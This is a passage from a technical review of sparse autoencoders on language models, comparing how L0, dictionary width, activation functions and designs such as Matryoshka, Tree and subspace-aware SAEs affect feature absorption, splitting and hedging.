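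There is good evidence that a very low L0 causes mixing, since the theory, toy models and probing results all agree. The evidence for a target L0 of 200 is weaker, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it to rule out values that are clearly too low rather than to find an exact optimum.

### Absorption from 4k to 1 million latents

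Absorption increases with dictionary width in all three sets of SAEs that researchers have compared:

| SAEs | Widths | Language model and layers | Effect of greater width on absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 absorption rate | 16k, 65k | Gemma-2-2B, layers 0–17 | Increases |
| SAEBench's own SAEs | 4k, 16k, 65k | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Increases for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
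| Gemma Scope, SAEBench score | 16k to 1 million | Gemma-2-2B, layers 5, 12 and 19; Gemma-2-9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | Increases |

Karvonen and colleagues plot the scores, averaged over L0 values of 40–200 for their own SAEs. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, they report the same trend for both language models over a 64-fold range of widths. Exact values for each SAE are on Neuronpedia.

Reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved with width, even as absorption got worse. Wide SAEs can score well on interpretability despite absorption because many of their extra latents are specific, and a latent that fires only on "short" is easy to describe. The automated test is also poor at detecting when a general latent fails to fire. For each latent, a language model predicts which of 14 passages activate it, and ten of those passages are chosen at random. A random passage will rarely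 contain one of the few S-words that a "starts with S" latent misses.

A wider SAE is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants accurate reconstruction or a detailed list of specific concepts. A narrower SAE may be better for finding a latent that reliably detects a general concept, but it will probably have more hedging.

### Hedging by width

By contrast, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that the hedging degree fell sharply as the dictionary widened and was especially high at 4,096 latents and below. They didn't test SAEs with more than 65,536 latents, but they expect some hedging at any practical width, because even extremely wide SAEs seem to lack latents for some features.

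SAEBench's 4k SAEs have less absorption than its 65k SAEs, but hedging becomes severe at about that narrower width. Some of the 4k SAEs' general latents that look better on the absorption test may therefore contain parts of features that the SAE has no latents for.

L0 had only a small effect on the hedging degree, which seems to conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*, where too low an L0 affected every latent.

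The conflict may arise because the hedging degree measures how far old latents move when new ones are added. This should detect mixing caused by missing latents. But if the mixing comes from a limit on how many latents can fire at once, adding latents won't remove that limit, so the old latents should move less. The hedging degree could therefore miss much of the mixing that a low L0 causes.

### Why wider SAEs absorb more

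The toy models suggest that width affects the scores because a wider SAE has more word-specific latents, each of which can activate in place of a more general one.

Under-training of the wider SAEs' latents is another possible explanation, because Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens regardless of width. At an L0 of 80, those tokens produce 40 billion latent activations. Shared equally, that is about 9.8 million activations per latent in a 4k SAE but only 610,000 in a 65k SAE.

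Two results suggest that under-training isn't the main reason absorption increases with dictionary width. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained for much longer and show the same trend. The Matryoshka SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens as the other designs, so under-training should have affected them too, but their absorption hardly increased with width. Their general latents have to reconstruct the input without help from the more specific ones, which makes it harder for specific latents to take over from them.

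Neither result rules out a smaller effect of under-training. Karvonen and colleagues also released 16k and 65k TopK and ReLU SAEs from several points in training, which allow a more direct test. If absorption in the 65k SAEs was still falling at 500 million tokens, under-training could explain part of the trend. If it was still rising, the published comparison may understate the effect of width.

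The effect of width could also look larger than it is because the same L0 may be more restrictive for wider SAEs. In SynthSAEBench-16k, a typical input contains about 25 of the 4,096 most common features but 34 features in total. At an L0 of 25, an SAE with 4,096 latents could represent every active feature it has a latent for, but one with 16,384 latents couldn't. Some of the extra absorption in wide SAEs may therefore come from an L0 that is too low for their width. Researchers could test this by comparing SAEs at a suitable L0 for each width, perhaps chosen with $c_{\text{dec}}$, as well as at equal L0.

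The other explanation is that the absorption score can count very fine splits as absorption, and a wider SAE may have more of them. Accidental overlap with unrelated latents is a less likely explanation, because the number of active latents at a given L0 doesn't depend on width.

Overall, the growing supply of specific latents is the best-supported explanation, though nobody has measured how much of the increase it accounts for.

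### The effects of L0 and width compared

The table lists splitting twice because the two ways of measuring it have provided different evidence.

| Failure | Lower L0 | Greater width |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | More | More, up to 1 million latents; only slightly more for Matryoshka SAEs up to 65k |
| Splitting, counted by the F1 rule | More | No clear evidence: Chanin and colleagues tested 16k and 65k SAEs but describe a trend only for L0 |
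| Splitting, found by comparing SAEs of different widths | No evidence | More |
| Hedging, measured by the hedging degree | Slightly more at very low L0 for BatchTopK; no clear effect for L1 | Less, up to 65k latents; no evidence beyond that |
| Mixing of correlated features when L0 is too low | More in toy models; indirect evidence in language models | No clear evidence |

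## L1, TopK and JumpReLU compared at equal sparsity

Raising L0 or narrowing the dictionary reduces absorption but makes other things worse. An activation function that produced less absorption at the same L0 and width would have fewer drawbacks. The evidence suggests that replacing a ReLU and L1 penalty with a newer design helps, but that the choice among the newer designs makes little difference.

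### The SAEBench ranking

The broadest comparison covers the 65k-width SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At commonly used L0 values, the Matryoshka SAE had the least absorption, the ReLU SAE had the most, and the other five designs were in between.

One of those five, P-annealing, also uses a ReLU, but its penalty is $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$. Training starts with $p = 1$, which is the L1 penalty, and gradually lowers $p$, so the penalty increasingly resembles a count of active latents. P-annealing consistently had less absorption than the Gated SAE but reconstructed less well.

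The next table compares absorption with reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues ranked the architectures on reconstruction at L0 values below 100, and Matryoshka, which isn't in the table, came fifth.

| Design | What limits the active latents | Reconstruction rank | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | A fixed average number | 1 | Less than ReLU |
| TopK | A fixed number per token | 2 | Less than ReLU |
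| JumpReLU | A price per active latent | 3 | Less than ReLU |
| Gated | An L1 penalty on the gate | 4 | Less than ReLU, more than P-annealing |
| P-annealing | A penalty that moves from L1 towards a count | 6 | Less than ReLU and Gated |
| ReLU | An L1 penalty | 7 | Most |

Karvonen and colleagues show the absorption scores only in plots. In the text, they don't rank TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU against each other or say how far behind ReLU was. If the gap between P-annealing and Gated held at every L0, as their word "consistently" suggests, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

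ReLU's last place seems real, but it depends on the training recipe. In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU had less absorption than the newer designs. Comparing designs at equal L0 may also disadvantage ReLU, because L0 counts every active latent, including weak false alarms that a JumpReLU threshold would remove. If some of the latents in a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 80 are false alarms, it has fewer useful latents per token than a JumpReLU SAE with the same L0, so it is in effect sparser.

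ReLU's disadvantage on absorption should be smaller when SAEs are compared at equal reconstruction quality instead of equal L0, because a ReLU SAE needs a higher L0 to reconstruct as well as a BatchTopK SAE, and a higher L0 reduces absorption. However, the ReLU SAE's latents would probably be harder to interpret.

### What each sparsity rule rewards

An L1 penalty depends on how strongly latents fire, whereas a count depends only on whether they fire. This affects how each rule responds to partial absorption. Take the orthogonal parent and child features from the earlier proof, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The table gives the cost of an input that contains both features, with decoder columns of length 1:

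| $\delta$ | L1 penalty | P-annealing penalty at $p = 0.5$ | Active latents | TopK error, $k = 2$ | TopK error, $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.48 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under L1, every step towards absorption lowers the penalty, and the early steps lower it most. About 65% of the total reduction has occurred by $\delta = 0.5$. The number of active latents stays the same until the parent's latent reaches zero, then halves. The P-annealing penalty also falls at every step, but it falls fastest near the end.

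A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents to $k$ instead of using a sparsity penalty. With $k = 2$, both latents can fire and the reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$, so training does not favor absorption. In a larger SAE, other features also compete for the $k$ slots. If the parent's latent is inactive, the SAE can use that slot for another feature and reconstruct the input better.

As long as the parent's latent is among the $k$ largest, a TopK SAE gains only from complete absorption. But with $k = 1$, the selection keeps only the child's latent for any $\delta$ above 0. The missing part of the parent then causes an error of $(1-\delta)^2$, which falls as the child's decoder column takes on more of the parent, so gradual absorption also reduces error when the budget is tight. The parent's latent stops firing once it drops out of the top $k$, even if it hasn't reached zero.

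These calculations suggest that L1 should more often leave the parent's latent firing weakly when something limits absorption, such as variation in the parent's magnitude. They also suggest that TopK should absorb less once $k$ is large enough for all the features present.

But they don't explain the whole SAEBench ranking. At $p = 0.5$, full absorption reduces the P-annealing penalty by 41% but the L1 penalty by only 29%. If the size of this reduction determined the amount of absorption, P-annealing would have had more absorption than ReLU, but it had less. Shrinkage may be part of the reason, since it lowers the main latents' contributions and can raise the absorption score.

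### A BatchTopK SAE with twelve features

Chanin and colleagues checked whether absorption occurs without an L1 penalty by training a BatchTopK SAE on twelve orthogonal features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those. The other ten features each occurred independently on 15% of inputs. They used more features than in the four-feature model because a TopK SAE doesn't learn the right features when $k$ is too large for its width.

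With $k = 2$, the latents for the parent and child showed a clear absorption pattern. This is what the budget argument predicts. The average number of features present is

$$0.40 + 0.40 \times 0.60 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$$

so an SAE with one faithful latent per feature would need slightly more than its budget of 2. Full absorption saves one active latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child. It lowers the requirement to 1.90, which fits.

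The figure's caption gives $k$ as 12, which is probably a mistake. With $k = 12$, an SAE with one latent per feature could activate all its latents on every input, so absorption would have no benefit.

The experiment shows that absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty, but it tested only one sparsity level, which allowed slightly too few active latents for faithful reconstruction. Repeating it with an average of 2.14 active latents or slightly more would show whether absorption disappears when the SAE has enough to reconstruct its inputs faithfully. BatchTopK makes this easy because $k$ doesn't have to be a whole number. The published result also gives only encoder and decoder similarities, which don't show whether the parent's latent was inactive or only weakly active.

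### L1 and TopK on Llama 3.2 1B

Chanin and colleagues also trained L1 and TopK SAEs on the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B. They used 500 million tokens and the same L1 coefficient throughout. The 2024 absorption test detected absorption in both the L1 and TopK SAEs.

This is a weak basis for ranking them. The Llama SAEs had L0 values from 27 to 110, and Chanin and colleagues don't give $k$ for the TopK ones or say whether they matched the two designs' sparsity. That range covers about two doublings of L0. In Dvořák's results for Gemma Scope, absorption fell by 44% on average with each doubling, so two doublings would cut it by more than two thirds. Differences in L0 alone could therefore produce a large gap in absorption between two SAEs, in either direction.

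The 2024 test also misses partial absorption. If L1 SAEs tend to leave the parent's latent firing weakly, the test would miss more of the absorption in them than in TopK SAEs. Chanin and colleagues say they only wanted to show that absorption occurs in every design. The Llama experiment supports that conclusion for L1 and TopK but doesn't measure the effect of the activation function.

### JumpReLU's threshold and weakly firing latents

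A JumpReLU SAE can silence a parent latent that would otherwise fire weakly. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show how such a threshold follows from a penalty on the number of active latents. Suppose the ideal activation of a latent is $a$, and the SAE can choose any non-negative value $z$ at a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z - a)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[z \neq 0]$$

Setting $z = a$ gives a loss of $\lambda$, and setting $z = 0$ gives a loss of $a^2/2$. The latent should therefore equal $a$ if $a$ is above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and zero otherwise, which is the JumpReLU function. If the penalty is $\lambda z$ instead, the best choice is $\max(a - \lambda, 0)$, a ReLU that shrinks every activation by $\lambda$. Replacing the penalty with a limit of $k$ non-zero values gives TopK.

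With $\lambda = 0.045$, the count penalty sets any activation below 0.30 to zero. In the earlier experiment with a parent of varying magnitude, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 and 0.12 on two of the inputs that also contained the child. The count penalty would set both activations to zero. The L1 rule with the same $\lambda$ would reduce them to about 0.18 and 0.08, so the latent would still fire.

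Silencing the parent's latent affects the two absorption measures differently. When the parent's latent fires at 0.22, the child's latent supplies about 0.78 of the parent, so SAEBench would score the token 0.78, while the 2024 test would count it as not absorbed. If a threshold silences the parent's latent, the SAEBench score rises to 1 and the 2024 test can count the token as fully absorbed. An L1 SAE could look better than a JumpReLU SAE on one measure and worse on the other.

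No study seems to have tested whether JumpReLU turns partial absorption into full absorption in a language model. Karvonen and colleagues don't identify the designs of the SAEs with the most partial absorption. A JumpReLU SAE also learns a separate threshold for each latent, so real thresholds may behave differently from the formula.

SAEBench's result files allow a simple test, since they give both the mean absorption fraction and the full absorption rate for each letter. If thresholds have this effect, full absorption should make up a larger share of total absorption in JumpReLU SAEs than in ReLU SAEs with the same L0.

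### TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK on four models

Zhu and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU with their new activation function, AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, including negative ones. This lets a single latent represent two opposites. In their example, one latent activates positively for "man" and negatively for "woman", whereas an ordinary SAE would need two latents.

They trained each design on two layers of four language models, with 16 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. They report 1 minus the absorption score. Converted back, so that lower is better, the results are:

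| Model and layer | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
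| Average | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

JumpReLU had less absorption than TopK in six of the eight cases, but the average difference was only 0.01. Zhu and colleagues set $k$ to about a tenth of the number of dimensions, which gives 230 for Gemma-2-2B, but they don't state the L0 of the JumpReLU SAEs. If absorption falls by 44% with each doubling of L0, an L0 5% higher than TopK's would reduce an absorption score of 0.25 by 0.01. The gap between TopK and JumpReLU is therefore too small to attribute to the activation function.

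AbsTopK and TopK use the same $k$, so their comparison is better matched. AbsTopK had less absorption in six cases, tied in one, and had more on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The largest difference was 0.07, on Pythia-70M, and the average was 0.02. Zhu and colleagues claim that AbsTopK beats both alternatives across the whole set of tasks, but their absorption results don't support this claim.

They don't report repeated training runs or error bars, so we can't tell how much of the remaining difference is noise. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32k latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B using ten seeds, and plotted the standard deviation of the absorption rate across seeds. Standard deviations for the scores in the table would help show whether a gap of 0.02 is larger than the noise.

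The argument for AbsTopK also gives little reason to expect less absorption on this test, because the argument concerns concepts with opposites and "starts with S" has no natural opposite. An advantage on spelling would have to come from something else, such as better reconstruction at the same $k$.

These scores are not comparable with those in the SAEBench paper, because Zhu and colleagues used the stricter thresholds from SAEBench's beta version. They also trained each SAE on about 123 million activations, a quarter of SAEBench's 500 million.

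### Splitting by activation function

There is much less evidence about splitting. SAEBench counts the main latents for each letter, but Karvonen and colleagues' paper doesn't compare these counts between ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU.

The choice of sparsity rule should affect only some splits. A combined latent for "red triangle" halves the number of active latents but lowers the L1 penalty by only 29%, so designs that limit the number of active latents might create more such combinations. Splitting "starts with L" into uppercase and lowercase lowers neither the count nor the penalty, because one latent fires on each word before and after the split. That split occurs because it improves reconstruction, which every design is trained to do.

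AbsTopK should reduce one kind of splitting, since it can represent two opposite concepts with one latent. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a latent for both "man" and "woman" but don't count how often such latents occur. Counting them would require labeled pairs of opposites, which the first-letter task doesn't provide.

### Hedging by activation function

BatchTopK SAEs had higher hedging degrees than L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty grows with every extra input on which a mixed latent fires. In a BatchTopK SAE, an extra activation increases the loss only when it displaces a more useful one.

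Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso also compared the two designs over a range of L0 values. This removes the difference in sparsity between their default SAEs but leaves several others. The learning rates still differed, and the BatchTopK SAEs had an auxiliary loss that kept latents alive. For the sparsest L1 SAEs, the penalty dropped when new latents were added and then rose again, because otherwise most of the new latents died.

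The gap also seems to close towards the model's last layers, so a result from the middle layer may not apply to every layer. If the gap is real, ReLU with L1 has more absorption and less hedging than BatchTopK, which would be another case where reducing one failure increases the other.

### What the choice is worth

The activation function affects absorption much less than L0 does, at least among the newer designs. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, switching from TopK to JumpReLU lowered the average absorption score by about 3%, and switching to AbsTopK lowered it by about 6%. In Dvořák's study, doubling L0 lowered the absorption rate by 44%. The two studies used different measures and different SAEs, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large.

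Moving away from ReLU with L1 is easier to justify than picking a particular replacement, because every other design in SAEBench had both less absorption and better reconstruction. Choosing between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU makes more sense on other grounds. TopK and BatchTopK let the experimenter set L0 directly, which makes fair comparisons easier. In a toy model, JumpReLU stayed close to the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties, which may help when the correct value is unknown. With any of the three, the harm from setting L0 too low can easily outweigh the gain from a better activation function.

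## Matryoshka and other designs meant to reduce absorption

Changing the activation function doesn't remove the incentive to absorb. The loss still measures only the complete reconstruction, which is no worse when a parent latent is silent as long as a child's latent supplies the missing direction. Several newer designs change the loss or the structure of the dictionary so that a silent parent increases the loss. The Matryoshka SAE is the most thoroughly tested of these designs. In most tests it reduces absorption far more than any choice of activation function, but it also brings back some hedging.

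### The Matryoshka loss

Bussmann and colleagues divide the dictionary into nested groups. In their main experiments, the smallest group contains the first 2,048 latents, and the larger ones contain the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. A training step works like this:

1. The encoder computes every latent, and BatchTopK chooses the active ones across the whole dictionary, as in an ordinary SAE.
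2. The decoder reconstructs the input using only the active latents among the first 2,048, plus the decoder bias. The squared error is the first term of the loss.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents. The remaining error is the second term.
4. The same step for the other groups gives three more terms, and training minimises the sum of all five.

With $n$ groups of sizes $m_1 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

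$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_i = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j\, d_j$$

For example, in the four-feature toy model, the parent $u$ occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child $v$ on 5%. Suppose the inner group has one latent, for the parent, and the outer group adds one for the child.

| Solution | Error of the inner group | Error of the full SAE | Sum |
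|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful parent and child | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Full absorption | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

On inputs with both features, the faithful inner group misses only $v$, for an error of 1. Under absorption, the parent's latent doesn't fire on these inputs, so the inner group misses $u + v$, for an error of 2. An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the full SAE's error, which is the same for both solutions. The Matryoshka loss doubles under absorption because the child's latent can't contribute to the inner group's reconstruction.

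Absorption can still occur if it reduces the error on other features by more than it adds. In a BatchTopK SAE, it lets a latent for another feature be active in place of the parent's. Suppose all features have magnitude 1, the parent's latent is in the first of five groups, and the child's is in the last. Absorption removes the parent from four of the five reconstructions, which adds 4 to the summed error whenever the child occurs. Activating a latent for another feature in the last group reduces the error by only 1.

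If the parent and child are in the same group, however, absorption doesn't raise any of the five errors. More than half of the latents (34,816) are in the last group, and the loss doesn't prevent the more specific latents in that group from absorbing a general one. First-letter features are common enough that they probably end up in the inner groups, so good results on them may not extend to rarer parents.

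### Matryoshka against BatchTopK

Bussmann and colleagues compared their Matryoshka design with SAEBench's baselines on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same training data in the same order. *C²R* reports a second comparison on the same layer and at the same width, with five training runs per design. *C²R* proposes a different design, so there was no reason to favour Matryoshka in that comparison.

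| Measure | Bussmann and colleagues, L0 40 | *C²R*, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption, BatchTopK | 0.49 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| Absorption, Matryoshka | 0.05 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
| Main latents per letter, BatchTopK | 3 | 1.10 ± 0.07 |
| Main latents per letter, Matryoshka | 1 | 1.07 ± 0.04 |
| Reconstruction, BatchTopK | 72% of variance | 0.962 (KL score) |
| Reconstruction, Matryoshka | 70% of variance | 0.960 (KL score) |

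The gap in absorption is far larger than the variation between runs. BatchTopK's lower score in the second test is roughly what we would expect from its higher L0. If absorption falls by 44% with each doubling of L0, as in Dvořák's results, a score of 0.49 at an L0 of 40 becomes about 0.23 at 100. The tests used different training text and possibly different absorption settings, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

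Matryoshka's advantage on splitting depends much more on sparsity. At an L0 of 40, BatchTopK needed three latents per letter and Matryoshka needed one. At an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had about 2.5 extra main latents across the alphabet and Matryoshka had just under two, a difference within the noise. BatchTopK's extra main latents can't explain its high absorption score at an L0 of 40, because counting more latents as main tends to lower that score.

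Reconstruction is slightly worse in both tests. The unexplained variance rises from 28% to 30%, a relative increase of about 7%. Setting the activations to zero damages the model's output, and the KL score measures the fraction of that damage the reconstruction avoids. Its shortfall from 1 rises by about 6%. At higher L0, Bussmann and colleagues found that the language model predicted text about equally well with either SAE's reconstructions. Training time increases more, by about 50% with five groups.

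In SAEBench, Matryoshka's advantage on absorption faded above an L0 of about 200. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage on one of the related metrics.

A test on GPT-2 small is less favourable to Matryoshka SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as baselines, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120. BatchTopK had the lowest rate of full first-letter absorption of the three, at 21.4%. Matryoshka had the least absorption on ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries, but its score of 46.4% was only modestly better than BatchTopK's 55.2%.

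The high L0 may explain part of this. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so an L0 of 120 is large relative to the model. When Bussmann and colleagues tested models trained only on board games, Matryoshka did about as well as the other designs up to an L0 of 150. Above that, it fell slightly behind on a chess model with 512 dimensions. *Tree SAE* tested GPT-2 small at lower L0 values, from 32 to 80, and found clearly less absorption with Matryoshka than with TopK. The two GPT-2 tests also used different layers, text and group sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of L0.

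### Why the inner groups hedge

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso raise the main objection to Matryoshka SAEs. Each inner group has to reconstruct the input without the later latents, so it is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. The innermost group in the main experiments has 2,048 latents, and the hedging degree was especially high at widths of 4,096 and below.

The inner group also supplies most of the active latents. *Tree SAE* lists the active latents by group for a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 80. The first 1,536 latents are 6% of the dictionary but account for 56 of the 80 active on an average token. Hedging in that group would therefore affect much of what a user sees.

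The two-group example shows how much hedging to expect. Suppose the parent's latent fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present, and its decoder column is $u + hv$. The child's latent can supply the rest of $v$ when the child is present, but nothing removes the surplus $hv$ when the parent is alone. If the inner group's error has weight $\beta$ and the full error has weight 1, the loss is

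$$\beta\,[\,0.20\,h^2 + 0.05\,(1-h)^2\,] + 0.20\,h^2$$

In general, if the child is present in a share $q$ of the parent's occurrences, the best value is

$$h = \frac{\beta q}{\beta + 1 - q}$$

Here $q = 0.2$. With equal weights, $h$ is 0.11, so the parent's latent contains about half as much of the child as it would in an SAE with only one latent. The hedged solution has a total loss of 0.044, compared with 0.05 for the faithful one, so minimizing the loss favors it.

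The amount of hedging would depend heavily on how often the child is present when its parent is. With equal weights, a child present in half of its parent's occurrences gives an $h$ of 0.33, but one present in 2% gives only 0.01. A single word such as "short" makes up a small share of all words that start with S, so first-letter latents may hedge little with any one word. Broader children, such as capitalised S-words, are a larger risk.

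### Changing the weights of the groups

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose giving each group's error its own weight. In the standard Matryoshka loss, every weight is 1. If the inner weights are 0, only the complete reconstruction counts, and the design becomes an ordinary SAE. The two-group example shows the trade-off between these extremes:

| Inner weight $\beta$ | Child in the parent's decoder column, $h$ | Extra loss from full absorption |
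|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The last column compares full absorption with the best hedged solution. A smaller weight reduces hedging but also lowers the loss from absorption, so the sparsity rule can more easily lead to it. The tuning that made the parent's encoder look clean in the toy experiments doesn't necessarily clean its decoder column, because absorption can't offset the hedging there. The best weight also depends on how often the child occurs with the parent, so no single setting can suit every pair in a language model.

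Bussmann and colleagues varied the design in several ways on Gemma-2-2B, with 200 million training tokens. They weren't testing for hedging, but their results fit the same trade-off:

- **Weights in proportion to the number of new latents.** This gives the inner groups less influence. The SAE preserved the language model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK, but it had more absorption than the standard Matryoshka SAE.
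- **Three groups instead of five.** The effect was similar, with better predictions and more absorption.
- **Ten groups.** Absorption fell slightly, but predictions and interpretability scores got much worse. The smallest group had fewer than 400 latents.
- **No gradients from later groups to earlier ones.** At low L0, absorption fell, but sparse probing and predictions got worse.

The last variant is the most informative. It trains the first group purely as a narrow SAE, so in the toy example $h$ would rise from 0.11 to 0.20. Extra hedging could produce worse probing alongside less absorption, although other causes are possible. These were apparently single training runs, and most SAEBench metrics can't reliably distinguish small variants of the Matryoshka design, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

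On SynthSAEBench-16k, the latents of Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features at least as well as those of BatchTopK SAEs at L0 values of 20 and 25. Even if the inner groups hedge more, the harm on this benchmark was no larger than the design's benefit, so the hedging objection doesn't show that Matryoshka latents are worse overall. The balance could differ in a language model, where the amount of correlation between features is unknown.

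### Tree SAE

A Tree SAE gives each latent an explicit parent. The latents form two or four layers, and every latent belongs either to one latent in an earlier layer or to the root. A latent with a parent can fire only if its parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = f_i(x)\;\mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{parent}(i)}^*(x) > 0\big]$$

The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training also occasionally moves dead latents to new parents, favouring parents with a large accumulated error.

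If the latent for "short" is a child of the latent for "starts with S", the S latent must fire whenever the "short" latent does. But the rule only requires the parent to fire above zero, so partial absorption is still possible. Each latent also has only one parent, although "short" fits under both "starts with S" and "adjective". If the "short" latent is instead a child of the adjective latent or the root, it can still absorb the S direction.

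*Tree SAE* compares its design with TopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and L0 values of 32, 48, 64 and 80. It matches the L0 of each Tree layer to that of the corresponding Matryoshka group, which makes those two designs unusually comparable. The paper plots the scores without giving exact values. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption and split counts, and did clearly better than TopK on both measures, while Matching Pursuit did worse than TopK on both. With about 6,000 latents and an L0 of 8, the Tree SAE did better than Matryoshka, but at larger widths the two were about equal.

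The Tree SAE also reconstructed better than both TopK and Matryoshka, which would remove the Matryoshka design's most obvious drawback, but it had more dead latents. In one experiment, moving dead latents to new parents brought the dead share close to zero in every layer. Without these moves, it was 8% in the third layer. That experiment used the auxiliary loss in all layers, whereas the SAEs in the main comparison used it only in the first, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

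A Tree SAE with fewer live latents could score well on absorption partly because it is effectively smaller than its nominal width. The comparison would be stronger if the SAEs had equal numbers of live latents.

The hedging objection also applies to Tree SAEs, because the first layer of a four-layer Tree SAE has only 1,536 latents and must reconstruct the input on its own. One measurement suggests that hedging isn't severe. Among pairs in which the parent always fires with the child, the average absolute cosine similarity between their decoder columns was 0.044 in a two-layer Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. For comparison, a parent that contained 0.11 units of each child would give a similarity of about 0.11. But these pairs include unrelated latents that happen to fire together, which could hide hedging in the real parent-child pairs.

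### Subspace-aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi address a different cause of splitting. Some concepts seem to need more than one direction, such as the months, whose activations form a ring in Mistral-7B. An ordinary latent has one direction, so an SAE that uses one latent per input needs many latents to cover a ring. To keep the error below 10% of the activation's length, each latent can cover about 11.5 degrees, so a full circle takes 32 latents. If two dimensions can be active together, two directions and their signed coordinates are enough.

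The subspace-aware SAE (SASA) replaces single latents with groups of decoder columns. The version trained on GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six columns. Its encoder computes a six-number vector for each group and keeps the 20 groups with the longest vectors. All six columns of an active group can contribute, positively or negatively, so the L0 is $20 \times 6 = 120$. A penalty encourages groups to use fewer dimensions when a concept doesn't need all six.

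They trained the designs on the same 300 million tokens, at layer 7, with three seeds each:

| Measure | BatchTopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, mean | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Absorption in ten concept families, mean | 55.2% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying a family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
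| Automated interpretability | 87.7% | 83.2% |

SASA's lower absorption on the first-letter task is more convincing than its result in the family test. On the first-letter task, Dalili and Mahdavi scored individual coordinates for every design, so SASA didn't gain from counting six columns as one unit. In the family test, they compared a whole SASA group with a single latent from the other designs. A six-column group has more room for a concept, which makes a lower absorption score easier to achieve.

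Their test of group size supports this concern. Reducing the groups from six columns to two raised mean absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9% on first letters, but from 23.9% to 43.4% on families, close to Matryoshka's 46.4%. Most of the advantage on families therefore depends on the larger groups. The test of identifying a family member is fairer, because every design could use at most six decoder columns.

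The drawbacks are larger than Matryoshka's. The shortfall in language-model performance rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. Groups are also harder to describe than single latents, because the same group can respond to several related values. In one group, days, months, years and seasons occupied different regions. To tell which month occurred, someone has to interpret the group's six coordinates as well as its overall strength.

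On Mistral-7B, mean absorption was 25.9% for SASA and 66.1% for a public ReLU SAE. This comparison is less well matched, because the public SAE wasn't trained alongside SASA and ReLU was the worst design for absorption in SAEBench. Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the model uses the groups. Removing one group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace had no effect. The group clearly matters, but much of the model's information about months must remain outside it.

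### Penalties on similar directions

Under absorption, the child's decoder column contains part of the parent's direction. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalizes high cosine similarity between latents. In the toy model, full absorption raises the similarity between the parent's and child's columns from 0 to 0.71, so such a penalty would strongly discourage absorption.

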